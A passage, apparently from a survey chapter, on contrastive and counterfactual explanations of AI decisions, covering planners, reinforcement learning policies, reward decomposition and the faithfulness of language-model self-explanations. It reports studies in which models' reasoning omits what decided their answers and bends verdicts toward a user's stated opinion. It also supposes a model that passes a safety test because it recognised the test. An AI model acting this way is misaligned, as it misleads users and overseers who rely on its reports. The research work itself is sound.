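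Rebecca Eifler and colleagues developed a way of finding such sets. It starts from *plan properties*, which *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) defines as conditions that any given plan either meets or fails. The program then looks for properties that exclude one another, so that every plan with one group of them lacks something in another group. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, treat these properties as goals and use two definitions:

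- A *minimal unsolvable subset* is a set of goals that no plan can satisfy together, although some plan satisfies any smaller part of it.
- A *minimal correction set* is a set of goals that makes the remaining goals achievable if one gives it up, although giving up only part of it would not be enough.

For the robot, the deadline and the second sample form a minimal unsolvable subset, and each is a correction set on its own. Now suppose a shortcut through the lobby would cut the trip with the clinic to 11 minutes, but the hospital wants robots to stay out of the lobby. The deadline, the second sample and the lobby rule then form a three-way conflict. Any two of them are compatible, so blaming the deadline alone would be misleading.

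To explain why a plan does not satisfy some goal, the program takes the conflicts that contain only this goal and goals the plan already satisfies. It removes the goal in question from each, and keeps the smallest sets that remain. There are three possible results:

- If it finds no such conflict, the plan could have satisfied the goal without giving up any other.
- If a conflict has nothing left in it, the goal is impossible whatever else one gives up.
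- Otherwise, the sets that are left contain the goals that stand in the way. In the original version of the nurse's question, this is the deadline.

When there is no conflict, the program can show that the robot could have collected the sample, but not why the planner left it out. Like replanning, the method shows which plans exist but not how the planner chose one.

Fouilhé and colleagues extended the method to questions such as "how can I achieve this?", which the program answers from the correction sets. They also added a language model that translates the user's question into one of the formal types and the formal answer back into English. An algorithm designed to find conflicts still does so. The language model correctly translated 91 of the 100 questions they checked, but they did not measure whether its English answers were correct, so it could still misstate a proven conflict to the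 user.

In a test of this approach, 131 people planned a family's afternoon. Those who used the language model scored an average of 20.8 out of 27, and those who used fixed templates scored 20.5, which is not a significant difference. The task had 19 goals, with 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets. One conflict is enough for a true answer, but with this many to choose from, the program also needs a way to find one the user cares about.

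### What a learned policy expects to happen

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The result is a *policy*, which selects an action for each situation. Many of these programs estimate a value Q(s, a) for every action a in a situation s, then pick the action with the highest value. Q(s, a) is the total reward the program can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy, usually with later rewards counting for less.

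If a user asks such a program why it moved up rather than right, it could report that up had a value of 8 and right a value of 5. This is exactly why it moved up, but the user learns almost nothing from it.

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, instead describe where each choice would lead. In their example, an agent has to cross a grid from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. A user asks why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it reaches the wall and then up. The program constructs a policy for the foil by adding a bonus to the learned values:

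Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).

Here Q_t is the learned value, Q_I is a bonus for the actions the user suggested, and Q_f is the value that the foil policy uses. With the values above, the agent would move right if the bonus for doing so were more than 3. The bonus is multiplied by e^(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the agent's present situation and the designer chooses σ. About 37% of the bonus is left at a distance of σ and almost none at 3σ, so the agent gradually returns to its learned behaviour.

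The published formula for the rewards behind this bonus subtracts the learned action's reward from the suggested action's reward. This would make the bonus negative whenever the suggested action earns less, so the subtraction should presumably go the other way.

The program then simulates both policies with a *transition model*, which predicts the next situation from the current one and the action. If no such model exists, another program can learn one. Classifiers turn the simulated situations into descriptions such as "next to the monster", and the program compares the descriptions for the two policies.

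Suppose the learned policy takes the agent through the forest to the goal, while the foil, the user's suggested alternative, takes it to the monster, which ends the run. Van der Waa and colleagues' basic comparison reports only what is unique to the learned policy, which here is the forest and the goal. It leaves out the monster, which the user most needs to know about. Their fuller version reports what is unique to either policy, so it would include the monster.

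The foil again needs completing, and the learned values fill in much of it. The agent may depart from the user's suggestion if another action has a higher value even after the bonus is added. Van der Waa and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the simulation shows how the agent itself would carry out the suggestion. But if the bonus is too small, the simulated policy may not include the moves the user asked about, so the program should check for them before it answers.

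These explanations are also only as accurate as the transition model. Even if the foil does lead to the monster, the policy may not have learned to avoid monsters. In the example grid, the monster and the traps occur in the same area, so the agent could have learned to stay away because of the traps alone. Running the policy again without the monster would help to show whether the monster affects its choice.

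Van der Waa and colleagues asked 82 people in a pilot study which example explanations they preferred, but did not test whether such explanations are true of the policy. People favoured explanations that covered the whole strategy and gave plenty of information. A later user study, *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), found that people often preferred complete explanations of a policy to contrastive ones, and that the complete ones were never worse if they were a reasonable size.

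### Splitting the reward into parts

*Reward decomposition* makes the values themselves more informative. The designer divides the reward into parts that mean something to people, and the program learns a separate value for each part. The values of the parts add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a).

Suppose the hospital robot has learned its routes by trial and error and loses one point for each minute of driving or charging. It also loses a point if it disturbs patients, who are more likely to be in the corridor.

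| Part of the reward | Corridor | Ramp | Advantage of the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | −9 | −7 | −2 |
| Charging | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Disturbing patients | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | −10 | −11 | +1 |

The robot takes the corridor because avoiding the recharge is worth 4 points, more than the 3 points it loses through longer driving and disturbing patients. The answer would be shorter if it mentioned only the recharge, but then the nurse wouldn't know that the choice was close.

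The robot used these numbers when it compared the two totals and chose the corridor, so the explanation is true of the decision even if the estimates are wrong. If the ramp doesn't drain the battery, the robot still took the corridor because it expected to lose 4 points by charging, although that is no longer a good reason for doing so. Replanning may give an answer that describes the ramp correctly but misstates why the planner chose the corridor.

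The parts have to describe the policy that the robot actually follows. If the program learned the value for charging as if saving power were its only aim, and the value for driving as if speed were, the parts would generally not add up to the total the robot uses to decide. The designer also has to choose the parts before training, because a robot that has learned only a single total can't split it up when the nurse asks.

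### Causal models of actions

The table doesn't show why the ramp leads to charging. Madumal and colleagues (2020) address this kind of question with a structural causal model that includes the agent's actions. The variables describe the situation, and the action determines which equations apply. For the hospital robot, taking the ramp lowers the battery, a low battery requires a recharge, and the recharge delays the delivery. To answer the nurse, the program would follow this chain for both routes, find where they differ, and report that the ramp would leave the battery too low, so the robot would have to recharge and arrive later.

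The designer draws the links between the variables, and the program estimates the equations from the agent's experience. The resulting answer is easier to follow than a list of points, but the equations describe how the world responds to the robot's actions, not how the policy selects them. If the policy learned to avoid the ramp for some other reason, the chain through the battery is still correct, but it doesn't explain the choice.

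### Rerunning an agent that follows rules

Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, compute the foil afterwards for agents that follow explicit rules. They call these rules policies, in the everyday sense of norms about what an agent may or must do. Their example is a program that schedules nurses. It may break a rule, but each violation adds penalty points, and the program tries to keep the total low. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus one for each missing nurse, and ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3.

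A user might ask why a nurse called Zelda has 3 February off. The program adds the constraint that she must work that day, makes a new schedule and checks its penalties. The new schedule breaks the rule that Zelda's first day off each week should be a Saturday, so the program gives this as the reason. Because the agent chooses schedules by their penalties, the explanation uses the same standard as the decision. If the original schedule had penalties too, the program would have to leave out those that the two schedules share, since they don't affect the choice between them.

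The second example is less convincing. A user asks why another nurse, Howard, did not get the day shift on 8 February. There are so many ways to rearrange the other nurses that the search for the best schedule doesn't finish. The program stops searching when five seconds pass without a new result and uses the latest schedule it found, which puts a nurse called Yanni on the night shift although she prefers days. The program then tells the user that if Howard had the day shift, "all possible schedules would violate policies".

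An unfinished search can't show this. There may be a schedule that gives Howard the day shift and breaks no rule. If so, the agent had no reason to prefer its own schedule and just found it first. The program adds a note that other schedules may violate different policies, but leaves out that some may violate none. It could accurately report that the best schedule found before the search stopped doesn't satisfy Yanni's preference.

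Merhout and Inclezan asked 12 people about these two explanations. Nine said the one about Zelda made sense at once, and nine said the same of the one about Howard. Five wanted more information about Howard's shift and three about Zelda's, but nothing in the wording would have shown them that the program's claims went beyond the information it had.

### What the designer should store

A planner can avoid most of these overstatements if it keeps a short record of its search. The table shows what a program could truthfully tell the nurse about the ramp, depending on what is in the record.

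| What the record contains | What the program can say |
|---|---|
| The planner calculated 11 minutes for the ramp and 9 for the corridor, and took the lower | The planner rejected the ramp because it would have taken 2 minutes longer |
| The planner left out the ramp because the map marked it as closed | The planner excluded the ramp because of the map. If the ramp is open, it takes 11 minutes |
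| The planner stopped at the corridor because it met the deadline | The planner did not consider the ramp. A check after the question gives 11 minutes |
| Nothing about the search | The ramp would take 11 minutes, but this may not be why the planner chose the corridor |

The record should also state whether the planner proved its plan was the best, ran out of time, or stopped at the first acceptable plan. This takes one line and would have prevented the false certainty about Howard's shift.

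To compute a foil later, the program needs a record of the situation at the time of the decision, including the map, the costs and the version of the planner. If the hospital replaces the charger between the robot's trip and the nurse's question, replanning with current data gives 8 minutes for the ramp, and the robot's choice looks like a mistake. For a learned policy, the designer should save the trained weights and the value of each available action, divided into parts if possible, because further training will change both.

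A complete record of a search is rarely practical, since a planner may go through millions of partial plans. Krarup and colleagues mention a tool that lets people browse the whole search tree for a problem, which may help a planner's developer but is unlikely to help a nurse. The designer could instead record only the kinds of choices people tend to ask about, such as which route the robot took and which samples it collected. That requires guessing the foils in advance. For foils the designer didn't foresee, the program can still replan, as long as it reports that it worked out the comparison afterwards.

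## Faithfulness: whether the explanation describes what decided

"The ramp would take 11 minutes" can be true without being the reason the planner chose the corridor. The nurse can't tell whether it was the reason, because the sentence is the same either way. Language models, which are neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, make this problem worse. They give a fluent answer to any why-question, whether or not the answer has anything to do with how they reached their decision.

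### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation need not be *plausible*, meaning convincing to its reader. When the classifier labels a picture a spider because of a web in the background, "because there is a web behind it" is a faithful explanation, but most people would take it as a sign that something is wrong with the program. They need to hear it because the program does have a fault.

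Researchers sometimes score explanations by comparing them with the reasons people give. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) does this for language models that explain a decision by editing the input to change it. Larger models' edits overlapped more with human reasons and more often changed the models' own decisions. The two measures can rise together when a model decides for roughly the same reasons as people. But for the classifier that relies on webs, a more faithful explanation would overlap less with human reasons, so agreement with people is not a reliable measure of faithfulness.

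### The argument for built-in transparency

The danger of a plausible but unfaithful answer is the main argument for making the decision procedure itself transparent. It runs as follows.

1. An answer to "why this rather than that?" must cite something that made a difference to the decision.
2. A separate explainer may cite something that made no difference, because nothing ties its answer to the steps of the decision.
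3. The person asking usually can't tell such an answer from a true one.

Conclusion: the process that makes the decision should also supply the reasons.

Cynthia Rudin made a stronger case in 2019, arguing that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use models they can read. If a simple explanation agreed with the black box on every decision, it could replace the black box. If it agrees on only 90% of decisions, it is wrong about one in ten, and a person asking about her own decision doesn't know whether it is one of those. Rudin also argued that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. In one of her examples, a short list of rules using age, sex and number of previous offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts.

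Her first point applies mainly to explanations that imitate a model over many cases. A contrastive answer covers one decision and one foil, so it can be both simple and correct. "Your income is 40 rather than 45" leaves out most of the lender's rule but accurately describes what separated this applicant from a referral. Her second point is a strong reason to use readable models for loans or bail, but it doesn't help with general conversation or translation, where nobody has a readable model that performs comparably.

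Wachter and colleagues' method suggests a reply to the whole argument. Anyone who can change an input and run the black box again can test an explanation without reading the black box. An invented reason will fail this test, because changing the thing it cites will leave the decision the same. The second premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since testing can also catch invented reasons.

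Testing inputs can miss a cause when there is a backup, as a colleague's staff card was for the coffee agent, but the agent's record shows which card it used. Someone also has to think of the right input to change. But a record can be wrong, as when Winikoff's algorithm reports a preference that played no part in the choice. Reading the process is probably the best way to find a candidate reason, and rerunning it with changed inputs the best way to check that reason.

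### Why language models are the hard case

When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the question and the earlier answer become part of the text that the model continues. The explanation it generates need not depend on what produced the earlier answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. Models may also give coherent but misleading reasons because of biases, fabrication or a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

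Many models write a *chain of thought*, text that works through the problem step by step, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text can affect the answer, but it may still leave out what mattered most. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that lists 14 television shows and asks for a story about two of them. Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 of its responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

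In another case, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model portrayed him as seeking peace in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 of 30 its reasoning didn't mention how it would portray him. A reader checking the reasoning in those 27 for false statements would have found none, but it omitted what determined the portrayal.

### Counterfactual simulatability

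If an explanation identifies what decided, it should help an observer predict what the model would do in other circumstances. Researchers call this property *counterfactual simulatability*. A formal definition needs four things:

- f is the model, which gives the answer f(x) to an input x.
- e is the explanation of that answer.
- C(x) is a set of inputs related to x.
- g is the observer, a person or a program, who sees x, f(x), e and a new input x′ from C(x), and guesses f(x′).

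The simulatability of the explanation is the share of new inputs for which the guess is right:

S(e) = the share of x′ in C(x) for which g(x, f(x), e, x′) = f(x′).

A high share may only mean that the model is easy to predict. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore also measure S₀, the share that the observer gets right without the explanation. They report the *normalized simulatability gain*,

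NSG = (S(e) − S₀) / (1 − S₀).

If an observer gets 70 of 100 guesses right without the explanation and 79 right with it, the gain is 9 out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 30%. An NSG of 100% means the observer makes no mistakes with the explanation, and a negative NSG means the observer gets fewer guesses right with the explanation than without it.

The result depends heavily on which inputs are in C(x). If C(x) contains only ordinary days, the false explanation that the coffee agent goes to Ann's office when her light is on predicts perfectly. It fails only if C(x) also includes days when someone else has used the switch.

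Inputs that are too far from the original cause a different problem. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The observer then has to predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. This depends on the weight the model would give for the bill, which isn't in the explanation, so a wrong guess wouldn't be evidence against the explanation.

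Language models also often give different answers to the same input on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* objects that faithfulness tests tend to ignore this, and that a single run should not count as definitive. This randomness limits how well any explanation can do. Mayne and colleagues estimated the limit for two models using a hypothetical observer who always guesses the model's most frequent answer. This observer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual explanations reached 35.6% and 34.9%. Most of the shortfall from 100% therefore had a cause other than randomness.

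### Counterfactuals that a model writes about itself

A user can also ask the model to write the counterfactual. For example, if the model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, the user can ask what would have led to a low rating. The model's answer might be a blood pressure of 110. To check this, the user gives the same model the patient's details with that blood pressure in a new conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second.

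*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used checks of this kind, found that the results varied greatly between models and datasets, and concluded that such explanations cannot generally be trusted. But even passing the check shows little, because a model can get a different decision by changing nearly everything about the patient.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven language models could write counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal. It used three small datasets, each containing every possible combination of a few features. One had 1,920 people, one for each combination of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, and the model predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. The others covered house prices and heart disease. Because the researchers had the model's prediction for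 every combination, they could find the smallest change to a case that would have changed its prediction.

Their main measure is the *excess distance*, which is how much further the model's counterfactual lies from the original than the nearest one that would change the prediction. They measured distance by Gower's method, which divides the change in each feature by the largest possible change and averages the results. For example, suppose a model predicts that a house with three bedrooms, two bathrooms, two floors and 2,000 square feet costs less than $1.5 million. The nearest house that would change the prediction has 4,000 square feet and is otherwise the same. The largest possible change in area is 9,500 square feet, so its distance is (2,000/9,500)/4, or about 0.05. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000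 square feet, the distance is about 0.67 and the excess distance is about 0.62.

When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models did something like this. All the counterfactuals from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2025, were valid, but they overshot by an average of 0.16 on the income data, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When o3 had to describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. The model would have given this house a high price, but anyone could have guessed that without knowing the model.

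The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work. Across the seven models, average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%, because most proposed changes were too small to alter the prediction. Those that did work were close to the minimum. No model found the exact minimum in more than 32% of cases on any dataset, whichever way the researchers asked.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some explanations for this. Rewording the request 20 times made little difference, and neither did using other measures of distance. Unstable predictions weren't the main problem. When they varied the wording of one model's income task 50 times, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed every time. Some models had trouble comparing distances, but o3 compared them perfectly in a separate test.

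The reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, suggests that the missing step was self-prediction. In 30 chains of thought that the researchers read, it compared distances correctly but didn't try to predict its own answer. It often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model that it couldn't examine. Explicitly instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for predicting how it would respond in a separate conversation.

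These models are now old, and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* reports more favourable results. It finds a strong correlation (0.87) between a model's size and how often its edits change its own prediction, and the edits stay close to the original text. However, it measures how similar the edited text is to the original, whereas the earlier study measured how much of the change was unnecessary. An edit that replaces three words is close to the original, but it isn't minimal if replacing one would have been enough. The newer result therefore doesn't show that larger models can locate the point at which their answers change.

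### Predicting a model from its explanation

Ordinary explanations did better when Mayne and colleagues tested them in 2026. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, questions about patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar question that differed in at most two features. To keep these similar questions realistic, the researchers took nearly all of them from real records.

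Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions. The NSG ranged from 11% to 37% across models, so the best model's explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. By subject, the NSG was highest for diabetes, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

The researchers classed between 5% and 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle requires driving on in both versions, so it can't have decided both choices. The researchers collected only one answer per question, so chance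 might account for a single reversal, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the comparison changed a person's education or occupation. Changes of sex, race or age made no difference, which gives little support to the suspicion that models hide their reliance on sensitive features. Mayne and colleagues think most failures come from the difficulty of describing how relevant features combine.

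Other language models may not be good stand-ins for human readers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked language models and people to predict how a model would answer variations of yes-or-no questions. On average, explanations raised a weaker model judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The accuracy of 28 human volunteers, who saw GPT-4's explanations, rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

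The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of this increase may come from seeing the material twice, since they appear to have made each prediction first without the explanation and then with it. But Hong and Roth describe cases where a convincing detail misled people. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. The comparison didn't determine the model's answer to the new question. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the new question.

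An explanation that raises accuracy by two points and confidence by more than a point could leave people worse off, because they will rely on predictions that are still wrong more than a third of the time. A designer who tested the explanations only on model judges would miss this.

### Training the reasoning to mention what mattered

If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-explanation, a designer can add a reward for it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use simulatability for this purpose. In the simplest version of their method, they plant a cue in a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and proceed as follows:

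1. The model answers the question with the cue, writing a chain of thought, and also answers it without the cue.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question, the chain of thought and the answer, and predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain of thought to describe the cue's influence accurately. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
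4. Training makes the successful chains of thought more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely.
5. The process repeats for up to six rounds.

The reward requires the reasoning to mention the professor when the cue changed the answer, and not to claim an influence when it didn't. It doesn't discourage the model from following the professor. The researchers score both requirements together with the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers and the share of uninfluenced answers that the simulator identifies correctly. A simulator that never detects any influence therefore scores zero.

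With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, this score rose by about 35 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator went from detecting 12% of influenced answers to detecting 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement also extended to kinds of cues the model hadn't seen in training. Instructing a model to reason faithfully helped much less.

In one example, a user describes a woman who ate a doughnut her husband was saving, and adds that they don't think this was morally unacceptable. Before training, the model's reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but gave a different reason for agreeing, which was that the offence was minor. After training, the reasoning first argued that the act was unacceptable, then stated that the model would adjust its response to the user's view. The final answer was the same both times, but only the second explanation shows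 that it would have been different without the user's remark.

The method worked much less well on general questions. In a second version, a language model wrote the counterfactuals, for example by asking the same question about a different object or by changing "most" to "least". Accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from more informative reasoning. Training on either cues or general questions didn't improve results on the other.

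The method also did little for cues *against* an answer. When a note marked an option as incorrect, the score rose only from 53 to 57, compared with 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer. The abstract presents this as a failure to generalize, but the description of the experiment reads as if the model had trained on these cues. If so, the method barely worked even on cues used in training, which is worse than a failure to generalize. Hase and Potts suggest that the negative wording may be the cause. Either way, a user can't assume that a model trained to report one kind of influence will report another.

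### Experiments on unplanned mistakes

Researchers who plant a cue know what to look for, but when a model makes a strange mistake in an ordinary conversation, they don't know the cause in advance. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find such causes. It collects many responses to real users' prompts, and a second model picks out unexpected behaviour. That model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

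In the main example, a user asked the model Gemma 3 27B to explain code that included a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including "max", then adds "min". With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, as one might expect from the parameter names. The table shows how often Gemma made this kind of mistake after various changes.

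| Change to the prompt | Wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | about 17% |
| Rename only "min" | about 7% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the two values do | 73% |

This is a good explanation of why the model gave 2 to 9 rather than 2 to 11. Lipton's difference condition lets the explanation cite the names, which made a difference, but not the surrounding code, which didn't. The table also shows that the mistake depended mostly on having both names together, which testing only the complete renaming would not have revealed.

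The researchers used thousands of such experiments to test three tools that read a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. One answers questions about the activations, one describes them in sentences, and one breaks them down into labelled features. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to judge whether an edit would substantially change another model's behaviour. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen edit that matters above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. Opus scored 0.814 with only the conversation to read, and 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools, so none of them helped.

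A description of what is active in a network can be accurate and still fail to identify what caused a decision. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The tool that writes sentences stated the causal link for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Its descriptions were sometimes misleading. In one conversation about the streaming service Twitch, Gemma requested data for the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The tool's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

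Karvonen and colleagues also used the results to train two models to predict whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved on new cases, on conversations from a different source, and on planted cues that the training hadn't included. They predicted about as well as Opus did from reading the conversation. The training generalized more broadly than Hase and Potts found, but the task is easier because the question names the possible cause and the model only has to answer yes or no.

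Good ranking also didn't always produce useful answers. The larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, still answered "no" far too often. It detected only 11% of the cases in which a user's stated opinion had changed its verdict on a personal dispute. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, detected 82%, with 9% false alarms.

Training the same models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. The larger model became better at attributing answers to planted cues, but the smaller one did not. On ordinary conversations, the models' explanations did not affect how accurately observers predicted their behaviour before training. After training, the explanations helped weaker observers but made stronger ones less accurate. The models had learned to write specific, confident counterfactuals, many of which were false.

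### Whether a model has inside information

The mixed results leave open whether a model has any information about itself that an outsider lacks. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations had a higher NSG in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In most families, this advantage could have come from the model's own chain of thought, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which didn't write one.

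Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size on the same experiments about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. This test is stricter because both models had the same opportunity to learn about the target. In the other study, the outside model saw only a single answer and may have described how it would have reached that answer itself.

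The two findings are compatible if a model's explanations reflect its general habits. A model that generally gives great weight to chest pain will probably also mention chest pain when it explains a diagnosis. Its explanation will be better than a stranger's, even if it has no access to how it decided this case. A second model could learn the same habits from enough examples. This would also explain why self-explanations do better on standardized records, where the same few features matter each time, than on mistakes with unusual causes. But this is only one possible reading, and Karvonen and colleagues note that other researchers did find an advantage with the same pair of models and planted cues.

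### What a correct prediction leaves open

All these experiments test what a model does when its input changes, so Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about the model's behaviour, not its internal computation. Their experiments show that the names "max" and "min" led Gemma to give the wrong range. CHIVE's written report also claims that the names override the model's own reasoning, but the experiments don't show that. The network might work out the right range internally and then discard it, or it might never combine the steps into a range. Either process could produce the percentages in the table.

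Some tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The lender that calculates scores and the lender that looks them up in a table are a counterexample, since they agree on every applicant though they reason differently. So even perfect simulatability can't show which steps a model went through. In practice, an explanation may also predict well on the tested inputs and badly elsewhere, as with Ann's office light.

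A failed prediction is also ambiguous, because the explanation may be false, it may be true but not cover what changed, or the observer may not have understood it. Failures are clearest when the explanation implies one answer and the model gives another, as GPT-5.2 did when it swerved.

For many purposes, it is enough to know how a change to the input affects the model's behaviour. A programmer who wants Gemma to describe the function correctly can rename the parameters without knowing what happens inside the network. A designer could also have the program test the model's explanation instead of trusting it. The program would make the change the explanation suggests, run the model 30 times each with and without it, and report the result: "With the names changed, the error fell from 26 answers in 30 to 1." That statement is true however the model came up with the suggestion. A full CHIVE investigation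 costs roughly one or two dollars, and testing a single suggestion should cost less.

This only works if someone can make the change without altering anything else. Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test, and its developers want to know whether it did so because it recognized the test. Its written reasoning doesn't mention being tested, and there may be no single phrase they could remove from the prompt to find out. They would have to look inside the network, but the tools that CHIVE tested could not reliably identify causes even where an experiment could check the answer.

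## What the explainee already knows

An explanation can name the right difference and pass every test of faithfulness but still be useless because the person who asked already knew it. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which Mr Johansson, who worked for years in asbestos manufacturing, has lung cancer. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer, but not where he worked, learns why he fell ill when she hears about his job. Someone who already knows about his job, but not that asbestos causes cancer, learns nothing from hearing about it and needs to be told what asbestos fibres do.

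The causes of the illness are the same for both listeners, so a definition that mentions only causes can't distinguish the useful answer from the useless one. Sokol and Flach therefore include the listener in their definition of explainability, which requires people to interpret what they see of a system "under background knowledge". Halpern and Pearl define this idea precisely.

### Four conditions and three listeners

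Halpern and Pearl define an explanation relative to an *epistemic state*, the set K of situations that the listener considers possible. A list of events X = x explains an outcome P relative to K if it meets four conditions:

- EX1: P is true in every situation in K, so the listener accepts that it happened.
- EX2: In every situation in K where X = x is true, X = x causes P, although it may contain superfluous events.
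- EX3: No smaller part of X = x meets EX2.
- EX4: X = x is false in at least one situation in K and true in at least one other, so the listener doesn't yet know whether it is true.

Suppose the coffee agent goes to Ann's office only if Ann is in and there are coffee pods left. Today there are pods but Ann is out, so the agent stays away. A visitor who knows this rule considers two situations possible: Ann is out and there are pods, or Ann is in and the pods have run out. For this visitor, "Ann is out" meets all four conditions. The agent stays away in both situations, Ann's absence causes this in the situation where she is out, the explanation cites only one event so nothing can be removed from it, and the visitor was unsure whether Ann was out.

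The same sentence does nothing for two other people.

| Listener | Knows the rule | Knows that Ann is out and there are pods | What explains the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Yes | No | Ann is out |
| Ann's colleague | Yes | Yes | Nothing, because he can already work it out |
| New student | No | Yes | The agent goes there only if Ann is in |

For the colleague, K contains one situation, so nothing can meet EX4. Halpern and Pearl accept this result. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) restates a later version of the definition, under which facts the listener already knows can still count as an explanation, though the paper calls such an explanation trivial. A program has reason to leave out such facts under either version.

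The student knows the facts but not how the agent responds to them. As far as she knows, it might avoid offices on Fridays. Halpern and Pearl's general definition covers people like her because K can contain different causal models as well as different facts, and an explanation can include part of a model. In Miller's restatement, EX4 still requires the listener to be unsure of an event, and the student isn't. But in one of Miller's examples the whole answer is a rule, so being unsure of either the event or the rule should presumably be enough.

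The four conditions don't require an explanation to be true. "The pods have run out" also meets all of them for the visitor, even though there are plenty. Halpern and Pearl point out that one can easily add the actual situation to the definition and require the explanation to hold there. A program that has to answer truthfully needs this addition.

They also allow for answers that are almost complete. Victoria is tanned, and a friend hears that she went to the Canary Islands. The trip doesn't quite meet EX2, because the weather may have been bad and she may have got her tan at a salon. If the friend puts the chance of sun at 90%, given the trip and the tan, the trip is a *partial explanation* with a goodness of 0.9. A designer could set a minimum goodness and let the program stop once an explanation reaches it, without adding the weather report.

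Their example of a broken television shows how an empty answer can pass the test for an explanation. The owner knows that the picture sometimes fails for no reason she can name, and when it does, the model may contain no explanation of the blank screen. But if the modeller adds a variable for the unknown reasons, that variable becomes an explanation. "An internal error occurred" would pass the test too.

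### Adding the foil

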